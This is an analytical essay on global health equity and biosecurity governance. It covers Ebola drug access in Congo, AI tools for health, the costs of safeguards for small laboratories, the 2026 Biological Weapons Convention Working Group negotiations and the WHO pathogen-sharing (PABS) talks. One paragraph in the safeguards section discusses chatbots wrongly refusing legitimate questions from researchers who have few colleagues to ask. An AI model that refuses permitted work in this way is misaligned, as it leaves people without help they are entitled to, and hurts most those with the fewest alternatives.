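The antibody drug shows the inequality most plainly. Peter Stafford, an American doctor who caught Ebola in Congo, received it in a Berlin hospital after his evacuation in mid-May, and recovered. At the time, the United States offered its doses only to Americans at high risk. It later changed this policy, as Reuters' *US provides Ebola treatment for outbreak in Congo, bringing trials closer* describes, but by then Congo had more than 1,000 cases.

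It is less clear how many people died because of the delay. Researchers had not yet shown that the drug works against this virus in people, and one recovery is weak evidence that it does. A doctor quoted in ABP Live's *US Ebola Treatment Puts Global Health Inequality In The Spotlight* (2026) also stresses that such drugs need proper storage and close monitoring of patients. Many Congolese patients died before they reached a treatment centre, so a larger stockpile would not have helped them.

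Of the Ervebo doses, 50,000 were for health workers and 20,000 for a trial, according to allAfrica's *WHO and Africa CDC Welcome the Allocation of Ebola Vaccines*. The obstacle to the new vaccines was partly commercial, because firms have little reason before an outbreak to develop a vaccine for a rare virus that mostly affects poor people. allAfrica's *New Ebola Vaccine Trial Launches As Outbreak Spreads in DR Congo* (2026) reports that the first trial of a vaccine specific to this virus began on July 24, ten weeks after the declaration. The international vaccine partnership CEPI had set aside $100 million for this research, but in October it still needed another $128 million for a large trial in Congo, about 8% of what the WHO now wants for six months of response. Infokava's *Ebola in Congo kills more than 6,000* (2026) says vaccination of patients' contacts with an experimental vaccine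 reportedly began on November 30.

Doctors Without Borders' *Ebola disease clinical trials must result in equitable access to treatment* (2026) calls for access plans to be made while the trials are still running. A successful trial doesn't determine who gets the treatment, and Congo has the most leverage to secure access while companies still need patients there. States are arguing over a similar exchange, of pathogen samples for a share of vaccines, in the WHO's Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS) negotiations.

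### What has AI done for health in poorer countries?

AI could narrow some of these gaps. The Global South AI for Pandemic and Epidemic Preparedness and Response Network (AI4PEP) supports projects led by researchers in 16 countries. *Democratising Artificial Intelligence for Pandemic Preparedness and Global Governance* (Rocha, Bonidia and colleagues, 2025) describes the network's work in Latin America and the Caribbean and lists tasks where AI can help, including predicting outbreaks, detecting new variants and tracing contacts. It is an opinion article by members of the network, so it is better evidence that the projects exist than that they prevent disease.

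Tuberculosis screening is a more established example. Since 2021 the WHO has recommended software as an alternative to human readers for interpreting chest X-rays when screening people aged 15 and over. The software is useful where radiologists are scarce, and health workers can take it to places that have never had one. Patients still need a laboratory test and months of medicine, so the software saves lives only if the health system can provide them.

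Neither example depends on the kind of AI that causes the most concern about biological weapons. AI that reads X-rays can't design a virus, and a model that forecasts dengue cases doesn't need access to dangerous genetic sequences. Poorer countries could still get most of the near-term health benefits under strict controls on a narrow class of biological tools.

The balance is different for drug and vaccine design, where the useful tools and the dangerous ones overlap more. The early gains are likely to go to countries that can turn a design into a product. The average country scored 45.1 out of 100 in the 2021 GHS Index for its capacity to test and approve new medical countermeasures. A Congolese scientist with an excellent design tool would still need a manufacturer, a regulator and money for a trial, and the Ebola vaccines show how long those can take even with international attention.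 India is better placed because it has manufacturers such as the Serum Institute, which is developing an Ebola vaccine with the University of Oxford. Poorer countries could therefore benefit a great deal from AI-designed medicines, but later and as buyers, on terms that others set.

### Who pays for the safeguards?

Many of the costs of safeguards are also fixed, so they take up a larger share of a small laboratory's budget. Suppose that certification, training and record-keeping cost a laboratory $5,000 a year. That is 0.25% of a $2 million budget but 10% of a $50,000 budget, where the same money could pay a technician's salary.

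Identity checks similarly disadvantage scientists at lesser-known institutions. DNA suppliers' customer checks already do this, and AI developers would do the same if they reserved their models' strongest biological help for vetted users.

Refusals by chatbots could do even more harm. A virologist in Boston whose chatbot declines a legitimate question can ask a colleague, while one who works almost alone may have nobody else to ask. People with the fewest experts around them have the most to gain from a good AI assistant, so they lose more when it wrongly refuses. They also have less influence over the company that wrote the rule behind the refusal.

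One country's funding rules can also affect research in others. In May 2025 an American executive order paused certain high-risk experiments on pathogens in the United States and suspended federal funding for such work abroad. There may be good safety reasons for this, but foreign laboratories that relied on American grants had no say in the decision.

Biosecurity rules probably place a modest burden on researchers in poorer countries at present. About 97% of biological AI models have no safeguards, and a scientist who finds one chatbot too restrictive can download another. Nobody seems to have measured how many researchers in these countries have lost time or projects because of the rules. The concern is mainly that the burden will grow if governments tighten the rules without considering these researchers. It is easy to overstate, since the same countries would benefit greatly from any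 safeguard that prevents an outbreak.

### A say, compensation, or both?

The case for giving countries without advanced AI a say rests on the common democratic idea that people whose lives depend heavily on a decision should have some part in making it. If a few governments decide how much biological risk from AI is acceptable, people in Kinshasa will also bear that risk, and they will have worse hospitals than the people who made the decision.

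Giving affected countries a say is more workable if their influence depends on how much they have at stake and on the type of decision. Otherwise, critics could object that nearly every country is affected by nearly every technology, and that giving them all a say on everything would block any action. Low-capability countries have a strong claim to help decide what level of risk is tolerable, which researchers may use restricted tools and who gets vaccines first. Their claim to see the confidential questions in a biosecurity test is much weaker, because the questions could leak.

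Few governments in the Global South are ready to take part in governing AI biosecurity. NTI's *Exploring AI-Biosecurity Governance in the Global South* looked at 141 countries and found that 27% had a national AI strategy and none of these strategies addressed biosecurity. It recommends that governments in the Global South press for risk assessments in the countries that develop AI models, while ensuring the resulting rules don't block useful work in health care.

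Victims can claim compensation only from someone who owes it. After an outbreak, they would have to prove that AI contributed to it, identify whose model the attacker used, and show that the developer had been careless. They would rarely be able to do all three, and any court award would come years later and could not undo the deaths.

Paying in advance would be more practical. Suppose that AI raises the yearly chance of a particular outbreak by a tenth of a percentage point, and that the outbreak would cost a country $10 billion. The country's expected losses would rise by $10 million a year. Developers or their governments could put that sum into its laboratories and hospitals every year, without waiting for an outbreak or for proof of who caused it. But nobody knows the real probability, so any figure would have to be negotiated. Developers would also argue that AI's health benefits should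 reduce the payment, but those benefits may go to other people. Cheaper cancer drugs in Germany, for example, wouldn't compensate people in Congo for an outbreak.

The case for help with compliance costs is easier to make. If richer countries ask a small laboratory to adopt a safeguard mainly for the world's benefit, they can see what it costs and pay for it, as they did during the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Many developing countries would add that Article X of the BWC already supports a claim to share in peaceful biology. Besides being fair, paying helps protect richer countries, because an outbreak that a Congolese laboratory catches in its first week is less likely to reach Paris or Chicago.

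Countries benefit more from having both funding and a say in decisions than from having either alone. During the Ebola outbreak, the United States announced it would fund up to 50 clinics in the affected regions, including parts of Uganda, but Uganda's health ministry said nobody had consulted it about treatment centres. A donor that doesn't consult the recipient may pay for the wrong thing. A government that helps write a rule may still be unable to apply it without funding.

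## What does the Biological Weapons Convention show about including every state?

The BWC, which entered into force in 1975, gives poorer countries a legal basis for claiming a share in the peaceful uses of biology. Nearly 190 states belong to it, including many with no biotechnology industry. Israel is one of the few that have not joined. The treaty has no inspectors to check whether members comply, and its only permanent staff are a small support unit in Geneva.

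### What the members promised each other

Article I forbids members ever to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons to deliver them. The article bans agents by their purpose rather than by a list of germs. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a meeting report by the analyst Richard Guthrie, calls this the "general purpose criterion" and explains that it covers even undiscovered pathogens. It would also cover a pathogen designed with AI, so the ban itself needs no update for AI.

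Compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention is hard to judge because it can depend on what the owner of a material intends to do with it. The same tank of bacteria may be legal in a vaccine factory and illegal in a weapons programme.

Under Article III, members may not transfer such agents or weapons to anyone, or help anyone make them. Article IV requires each member to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its own territory. The treaty binds states, so stopping individuals and small groups depends on national law. If a country has never passed a law against making biological weapons, its police may have no grounds to arrest someone who tries.

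Under Article X, a country that gave up biological weapons could expect to keep its access to peaceful biology. Members promise to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful purposes, and they have a right to take part in it. They must also avoid hampering one another's economic and technological development.

Articles III and X can conflict over a single order. Suppose a vaccine maker wants to buy a large fermenter, a tank for growing microbes. The exporting government worries that the buyer will pass the fermenter to a weapons programme and cites Article III. The buyer's government says that the factory makes vaccines and cites Article X, and the treaty doesn't specify who decides between them.

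### Who may refuse an export?

In practice the exporting government decides, under its national transfer controls. Many exporters coordinate these controls through the Australia Group, which mostly Western governments formed in 1985 after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Its more than 40 members keep common lists of chemicals, pathogens and equipment that need an export licence. Each government still decides on each licence itself, but before approving a sale it should consult any member that has recently refused a similar one.

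Exporting states consult one another to stop a buyer refused by one from going to another, just as DNA suppliers would share warnings. They also say that Article III requires them to check what they sell, because they have promised not to assist weapons programmes.

Importing states object that a group they don't belong to can refuse them goods without appeal, even though they have accepted the same ban as everyone else. Iran, which is also under American sanctions, has pressed this complaint especially hard. Governments rarely publish their refusals, so outsiders can't easily tell how many of those refusals blocked legitimate science and how many stopped something dangerous.

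The dispute isn't simply between rich and poor countries. India joined the Australia Group in 2018 but still argues for more generous cooperation with developing countries.

Transfer controls also complicated the most serious attempt to add compliance checks to the treaty. From 1995 its members negotiated a legally binding protocol that would have required declarations and visits to facilities. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the measures would not catch cheats and would put its biodefence work and its companies' secrets at risk. It also worried about the effect on export controls. The talks collapsed, and members did not put verification back on their agenda until 2022.

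### Two mechanisms, one deal

BWC members hold a Review Conference about every five years. The one in 2022 set up a Working Group to strengthen the treaty "in all its aspects", in the words of the mandate quoted in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). The group has seven topics:

- international cooperation and assistance under Article X
- developments in science and technology
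- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation
- help for members that face a biological attack, under Article VII
- organisation and finance

The Review Conference also asked the group to design two permanent mechanisms, whose main features the table sets out.

| | Science and technology advice | Cooperation and assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Tell members about relevant scientific developments | Help members to use biology peacefully |
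| Larger body | Review Group, open to all members | Advisory Group |
| Smaller body | Reporting Committee of independent experts | Steering Group |
| Main funding | Members' compulsory dues pay for the committee's experts | A trust fund that depends on voluntary contributions |

Delegations negotiate the science and cooperation mechanisms as a pair because some of them think both should have equal prominence. In February 2026, one delegation would not settle the number of staff for the science mechanism until it knew how many the cooperation mechanism would get. It wanted a "same and aligned approach for both mechanisms", according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. In August, delegates reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions would mirror each other.

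Pairing the two mechanisms can help states agree to both. Suppose one group of states gains 5 from the science mechanism and loses 2 from the cooperation mechanism, perhaps because it pays for most of the assistance. Another group gains 5 from the cooperation mechanism and loses 2 from the science mechanism, which takes up its few officials' time. Each group would block the other's mechanism if it came up alone. If they adopt both, each group gains 3 overall.

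But pairing the two mechanisms also means a dispute over one can delay both. For instance, a dispute about who may give money to the trust fund can hold up scientific advice on AI. A state that wants neither mechanism also has more opportunities to object.

The funding row of the table suggests that developing countries have so far got less out of the deal. India's delegate recalled in August that the talks had begun with a cooperation fund paid for by compulsory dues. Developing countries gave up the compulsory dues to win agreement, and the fund now depends on voluntary donations.

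### The session of August 2026

The Working Group met in Geneva from August 17 to 21, chaired by Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian ambassador. It works from one long draft report. The chair marks text green when delegations have accepted it in a formal meeting and yellow when they have accepted it only in informal talks. Even green text is provisional, because any state can reopen it if it dislikes the final package.

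In December 2025 the BWC Working Group ran out of time when delegates were just starting page 21 of a 29-page draft, according to CBW Events. By February 11 about 70% of the draft was green. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports 90.6% for August 18 and 93.5% in green and yellow together by the end of that session.

This is real progress, but the percentage measures the amount of text and is a poor guide to how hard the rest will be. One of the main disputes is over the words "by consensus". The table shows the positions delegations took on the main open points.

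| Open point | Who wanted what | Latest reported state |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions and refused transfers | Iran, Cuba and Belarus wanted to name obstacles to cooperation; the United States wanted to say that transfer controls are important | Partly agreed |
| Donors to the trust fund | The United States opposed wording that lets in donors from outside the treaty; all other speakers wanted more donors | Unresolved |
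| Consensus within the mechanisms | Russia insisted on it; others wanted to leave it out | Set aside by the chair |
| Role of the annual meeting of members | France wanted it to consider recommendations; Russia, Iran and Cuba resisted a larger role | Set aside by the chair |
| Choice of scientific experts | Most speakers wanted regional and gender balance; the United States wanted neither in the text | Unresolved on August 18, though delegates later agreed other rules on the committee's membership |
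| Verification | Russia wanted a legally binding mechanism; the United States refused to commit to one | Most topics for future talks agreed |

The argument over sanctions and transfers was probably the hardest. India and Norway drafted a compromise that asked members to keep their transfer rules consistent with the treaty, using wording that three earlier Review Conferences had accepted. The United Nations (2026) transcript for August 20, an unofficial record produced by software, shows that delegations soon sought changes. China wanted the sentence to name Article X, and Iran wanted it to mention export control regimes. The United States proposed an extra paragraph saying that national transfer controls help to prevent the spread of biological weapons. Belarus asked who would decide whether a control served that purpose.

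Each of these seemingly small changes would help one side in the next argument over a refused sale. An importer could quote the sentence against a refusal if it requires transfer rules to be consistent with Article X, while an exporter could cite Article III in response if the rules must be consistent with the whole treaty. By the end of the week, delegates had agreed to a rewritten paragraph on restrictions and one of its two sub-paragraphs.

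The dispute over who could contribute to the trust fund was less predictable. The European Union isn't a member of the BWC, although its member states are, so a fund limited to contributions from treaty members could not take EU money. The Dutch delegate said that unless the fund could accept EU money, the Netherlands would regard it as "defunct from the start" and give it nothing. India and Colombia also wanted as many sources of money as possible. The draft would have let members decide case by case whether to accept money from donors other than states. The American delegation still objected without explaining why, and Meyer complained that it had changed its position.

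Russia's demand for consensus affects how the new bodies would work once created. If a committee of scientists can report only what all its members accept, any one of them could block an inconvenient finding. Several delegations thought a report could record the disagreement instead. Speakers at an August event that UNIDIR helped organise said an open record of dissent is often more useful. Supporters of consensus can reply that states won't trust a mechanism in which they might be outvoted on national security.

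The rule already gives each state a great deal of power in the Working Group itself, where an objection to one paragraph can hold up text on a different subject. On August 17 the United States asked to keep a paragraph on verification yellow. Russia then refused to turn several paragraphs on science advice green, and in at least one case cited the American refusal. Its delegate said that Russia would move when others did.

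### The Tianjin guidelines

The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines are a voluntary model for scientists' codes of conduct. Tianjin University in China, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security in the United States and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, published them in 2021. The draft report asked states only to "acknowledge" the guidelines' development.

The United Nations transcript for August 17 records a long discussion of this sentence. The United States wanted to delete it. Russia wanted to keep it, call the guidelines "a model for voluntary use" and delete the more general sentence before it. Iran preferred to "take note" of the guidelines. China's delegate said that his country had already accepted "acknowledge" instead of "endorse" and would go no further. India didn't oppose the reference, but it wanted the text to show that the guidelines came from three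 non-governmental institutions and 20 participants, and that many countries had not taken part.

China also asked why the United States objected, but the chair moved on without an American answer. The content of the guidelines seems an unlikely reason, since an American university helped write them and they aren't binding. Rivalry between the two countries is more plausible, though the transcript doesn't prove it. If rivalry was the reason, a small group of the leading AI powers would have the same problem.

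### What can a delegation of one person do?

On the third day of the August session, Meyer announced seven groups of issues for closed informal talks, and five were active that day. Some small delegations privately told CBW Events that they couldn't follow everything because they had just one person available most of the time. Niger had raised a similar concern earlier in the session, when its delegate asked whether a small group would work in parallel with the main meeting, according to a United Nations transcript. Meyer suspended the main meeting on that occasion.

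Absence matters even more because of how the group reaches consensus. Meyer told delegations at the start that he would take silence as agreement with his draft. Any state can block a paragraph, but only if it has someone in the room who has read it and knows what their government wants. Much of the work also happens outside the main sessions. The February talks continued from 8 to 10 in the evening, and six more rounds of informal talks took place between March and August.

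Sponsorship helps with part of this. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the United Kingdom and the EU paid for experts from developing countries to attend in August. CBW Events counts 33 experts, while Meyer spoke of experts from 33 countries, so most of these countries probably had one sponsored expert each. One expert, however knowledgeable, can't attend five meetings at once. Running fewer groups at the same time would also help small delegations, but it would take more days than the Working Group has.

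Small delegations shaped the August talks. On the second day, when nobody could say where to begin, Niger suggested starting with the cooperation mechanism, and delegates spent much of that day on the two mechanisms.

Later that day Niger proposed a change to the rules for choosing scientific experts. The draft called for "due reflection of equitable geographical distribution". Niger's delegate objected that this required only a best effort, and asked for a committee "reflecting equitable geographical representation", so that its membership would actually be regionally balanced. The United Nations transcript shows that Cuba, South Africa, Panama, Algeria, Thailand, Iran and China supported the change. Meyer asked the American delegation whether it could join the consensus, and it replied, "regrettably, we cannot".

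The American delegation gave no reason for its position. One possible argument is that a committee on AI and biology needs rare expertise, and a regional quota might exclude a better-qualified scientist. But a committee drawn mainly from rich countries might know little about laboratories with unreliable power or about suppliers that don't screen their orders.

Niger had more success with a procedural question the same afternoon. Russia wanted to move a rule about where meetings take place, which seemed to require changing green text, and Meyer refused. Niger pointed out that delegates had accepted a British change to green text the day before, and suggested putting the Russian wording on the screen. After further suggestions, including one from China, delegates accepted a new paragraph and deleted the old one.

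Uganda made perhaps the most practical contribution, in the argument over transfers. Its delegate explained that foreign teams who help with an outbreak in Uganda may be acting under Article VII, which covers assistance after an attack. If the rule mentioned only Article X, it might not cover the equipment and samples they carry. Tunisia noted that transfers also concern Article III. Côte d'Ivoire agreed that the additions complicated the text, but all three countries wanted to keep the broader wording.

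Countries that build no frontier AI defended a compromise against changes proposed by larger powers, the opposite of what critics of large forums fear. Some of these countries were less accommodating. Iran and Cuba probably count as low-capability countries too, and Iran held back several paragraphs, including some it said it had no objection to.

### How AI entered the talks

Meyer opened the August session by mentioning recent reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not seen in nature. He probably meant the bacteria-infecting viruses that *Science* had described less than two weeks earlier. He warned that such abilities could outpace states' capacity to understand and govern them, and said this was why the group's work mattered.

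The science mechanism would be the treaty's main way of keeping up with science, so its timetable matters for AI. Some delegations wanted it to report only to the five-yearly Review Conference. Britain objected that holding reports back for years would seriously undermine the advice, a strong point given the pace of AI. Delegates settled on annual reports to members and a five-year compilation for the Review Conference. They had already agreed in February that temporary working groups could meet on 60 days' notice, or sooner if the experts agree.

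Researchers and civil society groups had asked for something similar. INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) came out of a dialogue among experts from the United States, China and other countries. It recommends that governments consider a process for giving BWC members expert advice on weapons risks from AI, and it calls for tests of highly capable models and screening of DNA orders. INHR is a non-profit with a base in Geneva, and its supporters include universities or institutes in China, Russia and the United States, as well as groups in India and Guinea.

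Only 4 of INHR's 20 recommendations concern international cooperation. Governments can carry out the other 16 at home or with companies. The document shows that experts from rival countries can agree on a fairly detailed programme, but they spoke for themselves and did not have to negotiate over sanctions or money.

The United States made the most ambitious AI proposal in September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) urged BWC members to spend less time on the details of the proposal and use the political opening. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* was more sceptical and recalled more than two decades of American opposition to verification.

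Some of the technology exists in early form. UNIDIR describes a project at two universities in Hamburg that uses AI to detect when the bacteria in an industrial process differ from those the operator declared. The researchers hope to do this without exposing the company's secrets. But such software needs data from inside the factory, and the BWC gives nobody a right to collect it.

Even good software would raise many false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 10,000 facilities are doing illegal work, and that an AI system flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest. It would flag 4 or 5 facilities doing illegal work and about 100 others, so roughly one alarm in 23 would be correct. These figures are made up, but the real number of illegal facilities is surely small too. Somebody would have to visit the flagged sites to find the illegal ones, which would require the inspection rights that members failed to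 agree on in 2001.

The American position in the Working Group was hard to reconcile with the speech. In February the United States wanted talks on verification to focus on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy existing ones. Many delegations resisted, and some wanted to include Article X, so that verification would also cover whether states share peaceful technology. In August the American delegation would not accept language on creating a legally binding mechanism. A voluntary system might still be useful, but it would mostly cover states that agreed to be examined.

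### Did including every state help?

Biological weapons have not spread as widely as many people feared in the 1970s. CBW Events gives the BWC a major part of the credit. No government now openly claims a right to have such weapons. Near-universal membership probably helps, because a state that started a programme would break a promise to almost every other country. It also means that countries negotiating a rule on AI-designed pathogens wouldn't first have to argue over whether a new weapon is legal.

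The evidence is weaker than that record suggests. The Soviet Union helped write the treaty and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. Many other states may have stayed away from biological weapons because they saw little military use for them. Nobody can know how many programmes there would have been without the BWC. The treaty probably made biological weapons less acceptable, but it didn't stop a powerful member determined to cheat.

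Critics of consensus can point to more than two decades without verification, and might add that the members of a smaller treaty would find it easier to agree. If each of 190 states independently has a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all of them accept it is only about 15%, compared with 90% for a group of ten. James Lewis's case for small groups rests on this arithmetic.

The August session suggests that objections are much more concentrated than this. Before it began, CBW Events noted that two countries, Iran and Russia, had raised objections in recent sessions, while the vast majority broadly supported the draft. On the first morning, Meyer also named France, the Netherlands and the United States among the states holding up text. Suppose instead that 185 states will accept a proposal and that five others each have a 70% chance of doing so. The chance of agreement is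 then about 17%, and leaving out the 185 wouldn't raise it.

The BWC is therefore stronger evidence against requiring unanimity than against including countries with little AI. Those countries also need some way to influence the result. Consensus formally gives them one, but in practice it favours states with enough staff to follow every discussion and enough power to withstand the pressure of objecting alone. Niger had broad support for its wording on experts but couldn't overcome opposition from the United States.

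The Working Group's final session was scheduled for December 7–11, 2026, and the annual meeting of BWC members for December 14–16, according to the United Nations' *Working Group on the strengthening of the Biological Weapons Convention, 10th session*. Neither meeting had begun as of December 4, so their outcomes are unknown. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 Review Conference, was optimistic in August but warned that the whole process could collapse if members failed to agree. According to CBW Events, calling a special conference wouldn't solve the problem, because past practice would require consensus there too.

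Even if members adopt the report, the 2027 Review Conference still has to approve it. Meyer wants that conference to include interim steps, because the new bodies might otherwise have to wait until the next one in 2032.

Other decision rules could prevent some of these delays. A majority vote would probably have settled the wording on regional representation in August. But it couldn't have made the Netherlands pay into a fund it considered useless, and a vote for inspections wouldn't by itself get inspectors into laboratories in a country that refused to admit them.

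## Does exchanging pathogens for benefits offer a workable model?

In the BWC talks, a country without advanced AI has little to bargain with except its right to object. It has more to offer in disease control, because many outbreaks start in countries with no AI industry. African countries have the largest number of outbreaks, according to allAfrica's *CPHIA 2026 Closes in Addis Ababa* (2026). A laboratory that finds a new virus there can share a physical sample or the virus's genetic sequence. Companies use both to make tests, drugs and vaccines.

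Researchers also use sequences to train biological AI models. Chan and colleagues describe how, during the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used models trained on protein sequences to predict how well variants would spread and escape immunity, and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments.

WHO members have tried twice to turn this supply into an exchange. They agreed on a system for influenza in 2011 and are still negotiating a broader one called Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS).

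### Indonesia and the influenza framework

For decades, national laboratories sent influenza samples to a WHO network free of charge, and companies used them to make vaccines. The countries that sent the samples had no claim to the vaccines. By early 2007, the H5N1 bird flu virus had killed more people in Indonesia than in any other country. When the Indonesian government learned that an Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian virus without permission, it stopped sending samples. Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, objected that Indonesia was supplying viruses for vaccines that most Indonesians could not afford.

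Withholding the samples put Indonesians at risk too. The WHO's laboratories needed recent viruses to see whether H5N1 was adapting to people and to keep possible vaccines up to date. But withholding them gave Indonesia leverage, because the virus did not spread easily between people and other countries could not collect the same strains from their own patients.

In May 2007 the WHO's members called for fairer sharing, and in 2011 they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness (PIP) Framework. Companies that receive virus samples through the framework sign binding contracts, although the framework itself does not legally bind states. The WHO's standard contract, *SMTA 2*, requires a maker of vaccines or antiviral drugs to choose at least two commitments from a list. One option is to donate at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine production to the WHO as the doses are made. Manufacturers that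 use the WHO network also pay an annual contribution.

*15 years of PIP implementation* reports that these payments have raised $350 million and that the framework has supported 86 countries. More than 100 contracts secure about 11% of future pandemic vaccine production, along with 250,000 diagnostic kits and up to 5 million courses of antiviral drugs. The money is a real but modest benefit. Even if all of it had gone to those 86 countries, they would have received an average of about $4 million each over 15 years.

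WHO's *Influenza* explains that contracts with vaccine companies entitle the WHO to a fixed percentage of their production during the next pandemic. There has been no influenza pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver. The contracts also don't bind the companies' governments, which could block exports, as India did with COVID-19 vaccines.

Influenza is also an unusually easy case. Vaccine makers need the WHO network every year to update their seasonal vaccines, so they have a commercial reason to stay on good terms with it. Most other dangerous pathogens have no such routine. The standard contract applies to companies that receive biological materials from the network. A company that starts from a sequence in a public database may never need a sample, so it may never have to sign the contract.

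### What each side would owe under PABS

PABS is meant to close that gap by covering sequences as well as samples, and pathogens other than influenza. WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left the details of PABS to an annex. Countries can't sign or ratify the agreement until they finish the annex. Geneva Graduate Institute's *Pandemic Agreement's Unfinished Chapter* describes the talks as a search for a "global grand bargain", in which countries quickly share samples and data and receive vaccines, technology and royalties in return.

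Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, reports that by the end of September delegates had broadly agreed on what should happen after a country detects a dangerous pathogen. He writes for the Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' demands.

1. The country identifies the pathogen and assesses the risk.
2. It notifies the WHO.
3. It makes samples and sequences available through approved laboratories and databases.
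4. Each sample and sequence gets a permanent identifier, so that others can trace it to its source.

Manufacturers' main duty begins when the WHO declares a pandemic emergency. Article 12 of the agreement, as reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), requires each participating manufacturer to sign a contract giving the WHO rapid access to a target of 20% of its real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests. The manufacturer must donate at least 10% of its production and reserve the rest of the WHO's share at affordable prices. A company that makes 50 million doses a month would donate at least 5 million, normally offer the WHO another 5 million at affordable prices, and be free to sell the other 40 million to anyone. The WHO would distribute its doses according to risk and need.

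The 20% applies only to companies that take part. If companies with half the world's production signed, the WHO would get about 10% of all doses, half of them as donations. The definition of a "participating manufacturer" therefore matters as much as the percentage. South Centre (2025), a research body for developing countries, records a proposal to extend the definition to universities, non-profits and state-owned bodies. It also records an Indonesian proposal to define an affordable price as the verified cost of production plus a limited margin, but the limit was still blank.

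An outbreak can also be severe without becoming a pandemic emergency. For a lesser international emergency, Article 12 only requires negotiators to include "options" for access to vaccines, treatments and tests. A country in Congo's position, with thousands of Ebola deaths, might therefore have no claim to the 20%. The 20% would also have helped little there at first, because nobody had a finished vaccine for that virus.

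According to Ramakrishnan, some developed countries want access to pathogens that could cause these lesser emergencies but won't commit to sharing products during them. One delegate from a developing country replied that, without benefits at that stage, countries like theirs would not accept a duty to share pathogens. Delegates have not yet agreed that sharing will be a legal obligation.

Countries also disagree about how soon to report a pathogen. Many countries, especially developed ones, want governments to notify the WHO within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The EU worries that a government might otherwise keep quiet about a virus that is not yet causing illness. Other countries want to assess the risk first, pointing out that scientists sometimes find new viruses in remote places where they pose no immediate danger to people.

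Delegates have not even settled the list of pathogens, though they mostly agree on combining it with criteria for new threats. Most developed countries want the definition to say "including" these pathogens, which would leave it open to others. Many developing countries prefer "comprised of", so that they know exactly what they would have to share and what companies would owe them.

### The African and European designs

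In July the Africa Group and the EU put forward competing designs for access to samples and sequences. Both use a network of laboratories coordinated by the WHO, recognised databases and permanent identifiers, according to *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026). They differ mainly in who controls the data and when a user has to promise something in return.

| | Federated model (Africa Group) | Hybrid model (EU) |
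|---|---|---|
| Where sequences are kept | National or regional databases, with no raw downloads unless the supplying country allows them | Various recognised databases, including open ones |
| Who can use them | Registered users who have accepted the terms | Depends on the database, and some allow anonymous use |
| When users accept benefit-sharing | Before access | Before access, later or never, depending on the route |
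| Main argument for it | Countries keep control and can see who uses their data | It fits the ways scientists already share data |
| Main objection | It could slow research | Companies could use the open route and owe nothing |

The EU model has three access routes, named after traffic-light colours. Recipients on the green route don't have to sign a benefit-sharing contract, those on the orange route promise to sign one later, and those on the red route sign before getting access. Shashikant and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO*, object that the orange route has no deadline for signing and no penalty for a company that never signs. *PABS hybrid landing zone* (2026) stresses that each country could choose its own route and that none would have to share openly.

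That choice is worth less once an outbreak crosses borders. If each affected country has an independent 20% chance of choosing the green route, the chance that at least one shares the virus without conditions is about 49% with three affected countries and 89% with ten. This is another weakest-link problem, because a company could get the virus from the most generous country, and the others' contracts would then lose much of their force.

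The main practical question about the African model is speed. Its supporters say that a similar European genomics project connects 22 countries and answers queries in about 5 to 30 minutes (Cullinan, 2026, *Pandemic Talks*). That shows the technology can work, but it may not work as well in a country with unreliable electricity and few data specialists, which is why the Africa Group also wants money for laboratories and training.

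The Africa Group has a powerful ally in the Group for Equity, an alliance of 33 countries that includes Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa, so the talks do not divide countries with advanced AI from those without it. In December 2025 more than 80 states, mostly from the two groups, submitted draft contracts that would link access to pathogens with benefits from the start.

Buder reports that the EU and other industrialised countries object to putting the same full requirements on every user from the earliest stage of research. They think this could slow science, burden small companies and push users to get pathogens elsewhere. The EU's chief negotiator, Americo Zampetti, has criticised the developing countries' approach as "transactional". Indonesia replied for the Group for Equity that it is not unusual to want to know what each side has promised (Cullinan, 2026, *Developing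 Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma*).

Caribbean states have a more concrete reason to distrust voluntary promises. According to Shashikant and Ramakrishnan, these states told the meeting in July that countries had shared COVID-19 viruses and sequences promptly, yet small islands were still among the last to get vaccines because they had little buying power.

Developing countries won an important point in May 2026, when the World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, extended the talks by a year and made legally binding contracts part of the negotiators' task. The two sides still disagree about whether the annex should contain complete standard contracts or only minimum terms for the WHO to build on.

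The ninth round ended on November 13, and its Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, said it had made significant progress on both access and benefits. Three more rounds will follow in January, February and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). The new target is the World Health Assembly of May 2027. Negotiators have an interest in sounding hopeful, and they have already missed one deadline. The United States, home to some of the largest vaccine makers, stopped taking part in January 2025.

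### Is access to a pathogen strong leverage?

Knowledge Ecology International (KEI), an access-to-medicines non-profit, shares the goal of fairer vaccine distribution but thinks PABS relies on the wrong leverage. *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations* (Love, 2026), a briefing for negotiators, argues that companies can often get a pathogen or its sequence elsewhere, so refusing them access gives countries little power. It adds that conditions on access would hinder scientific collaboration, and that proving which sequence a company used may be technically impractical.

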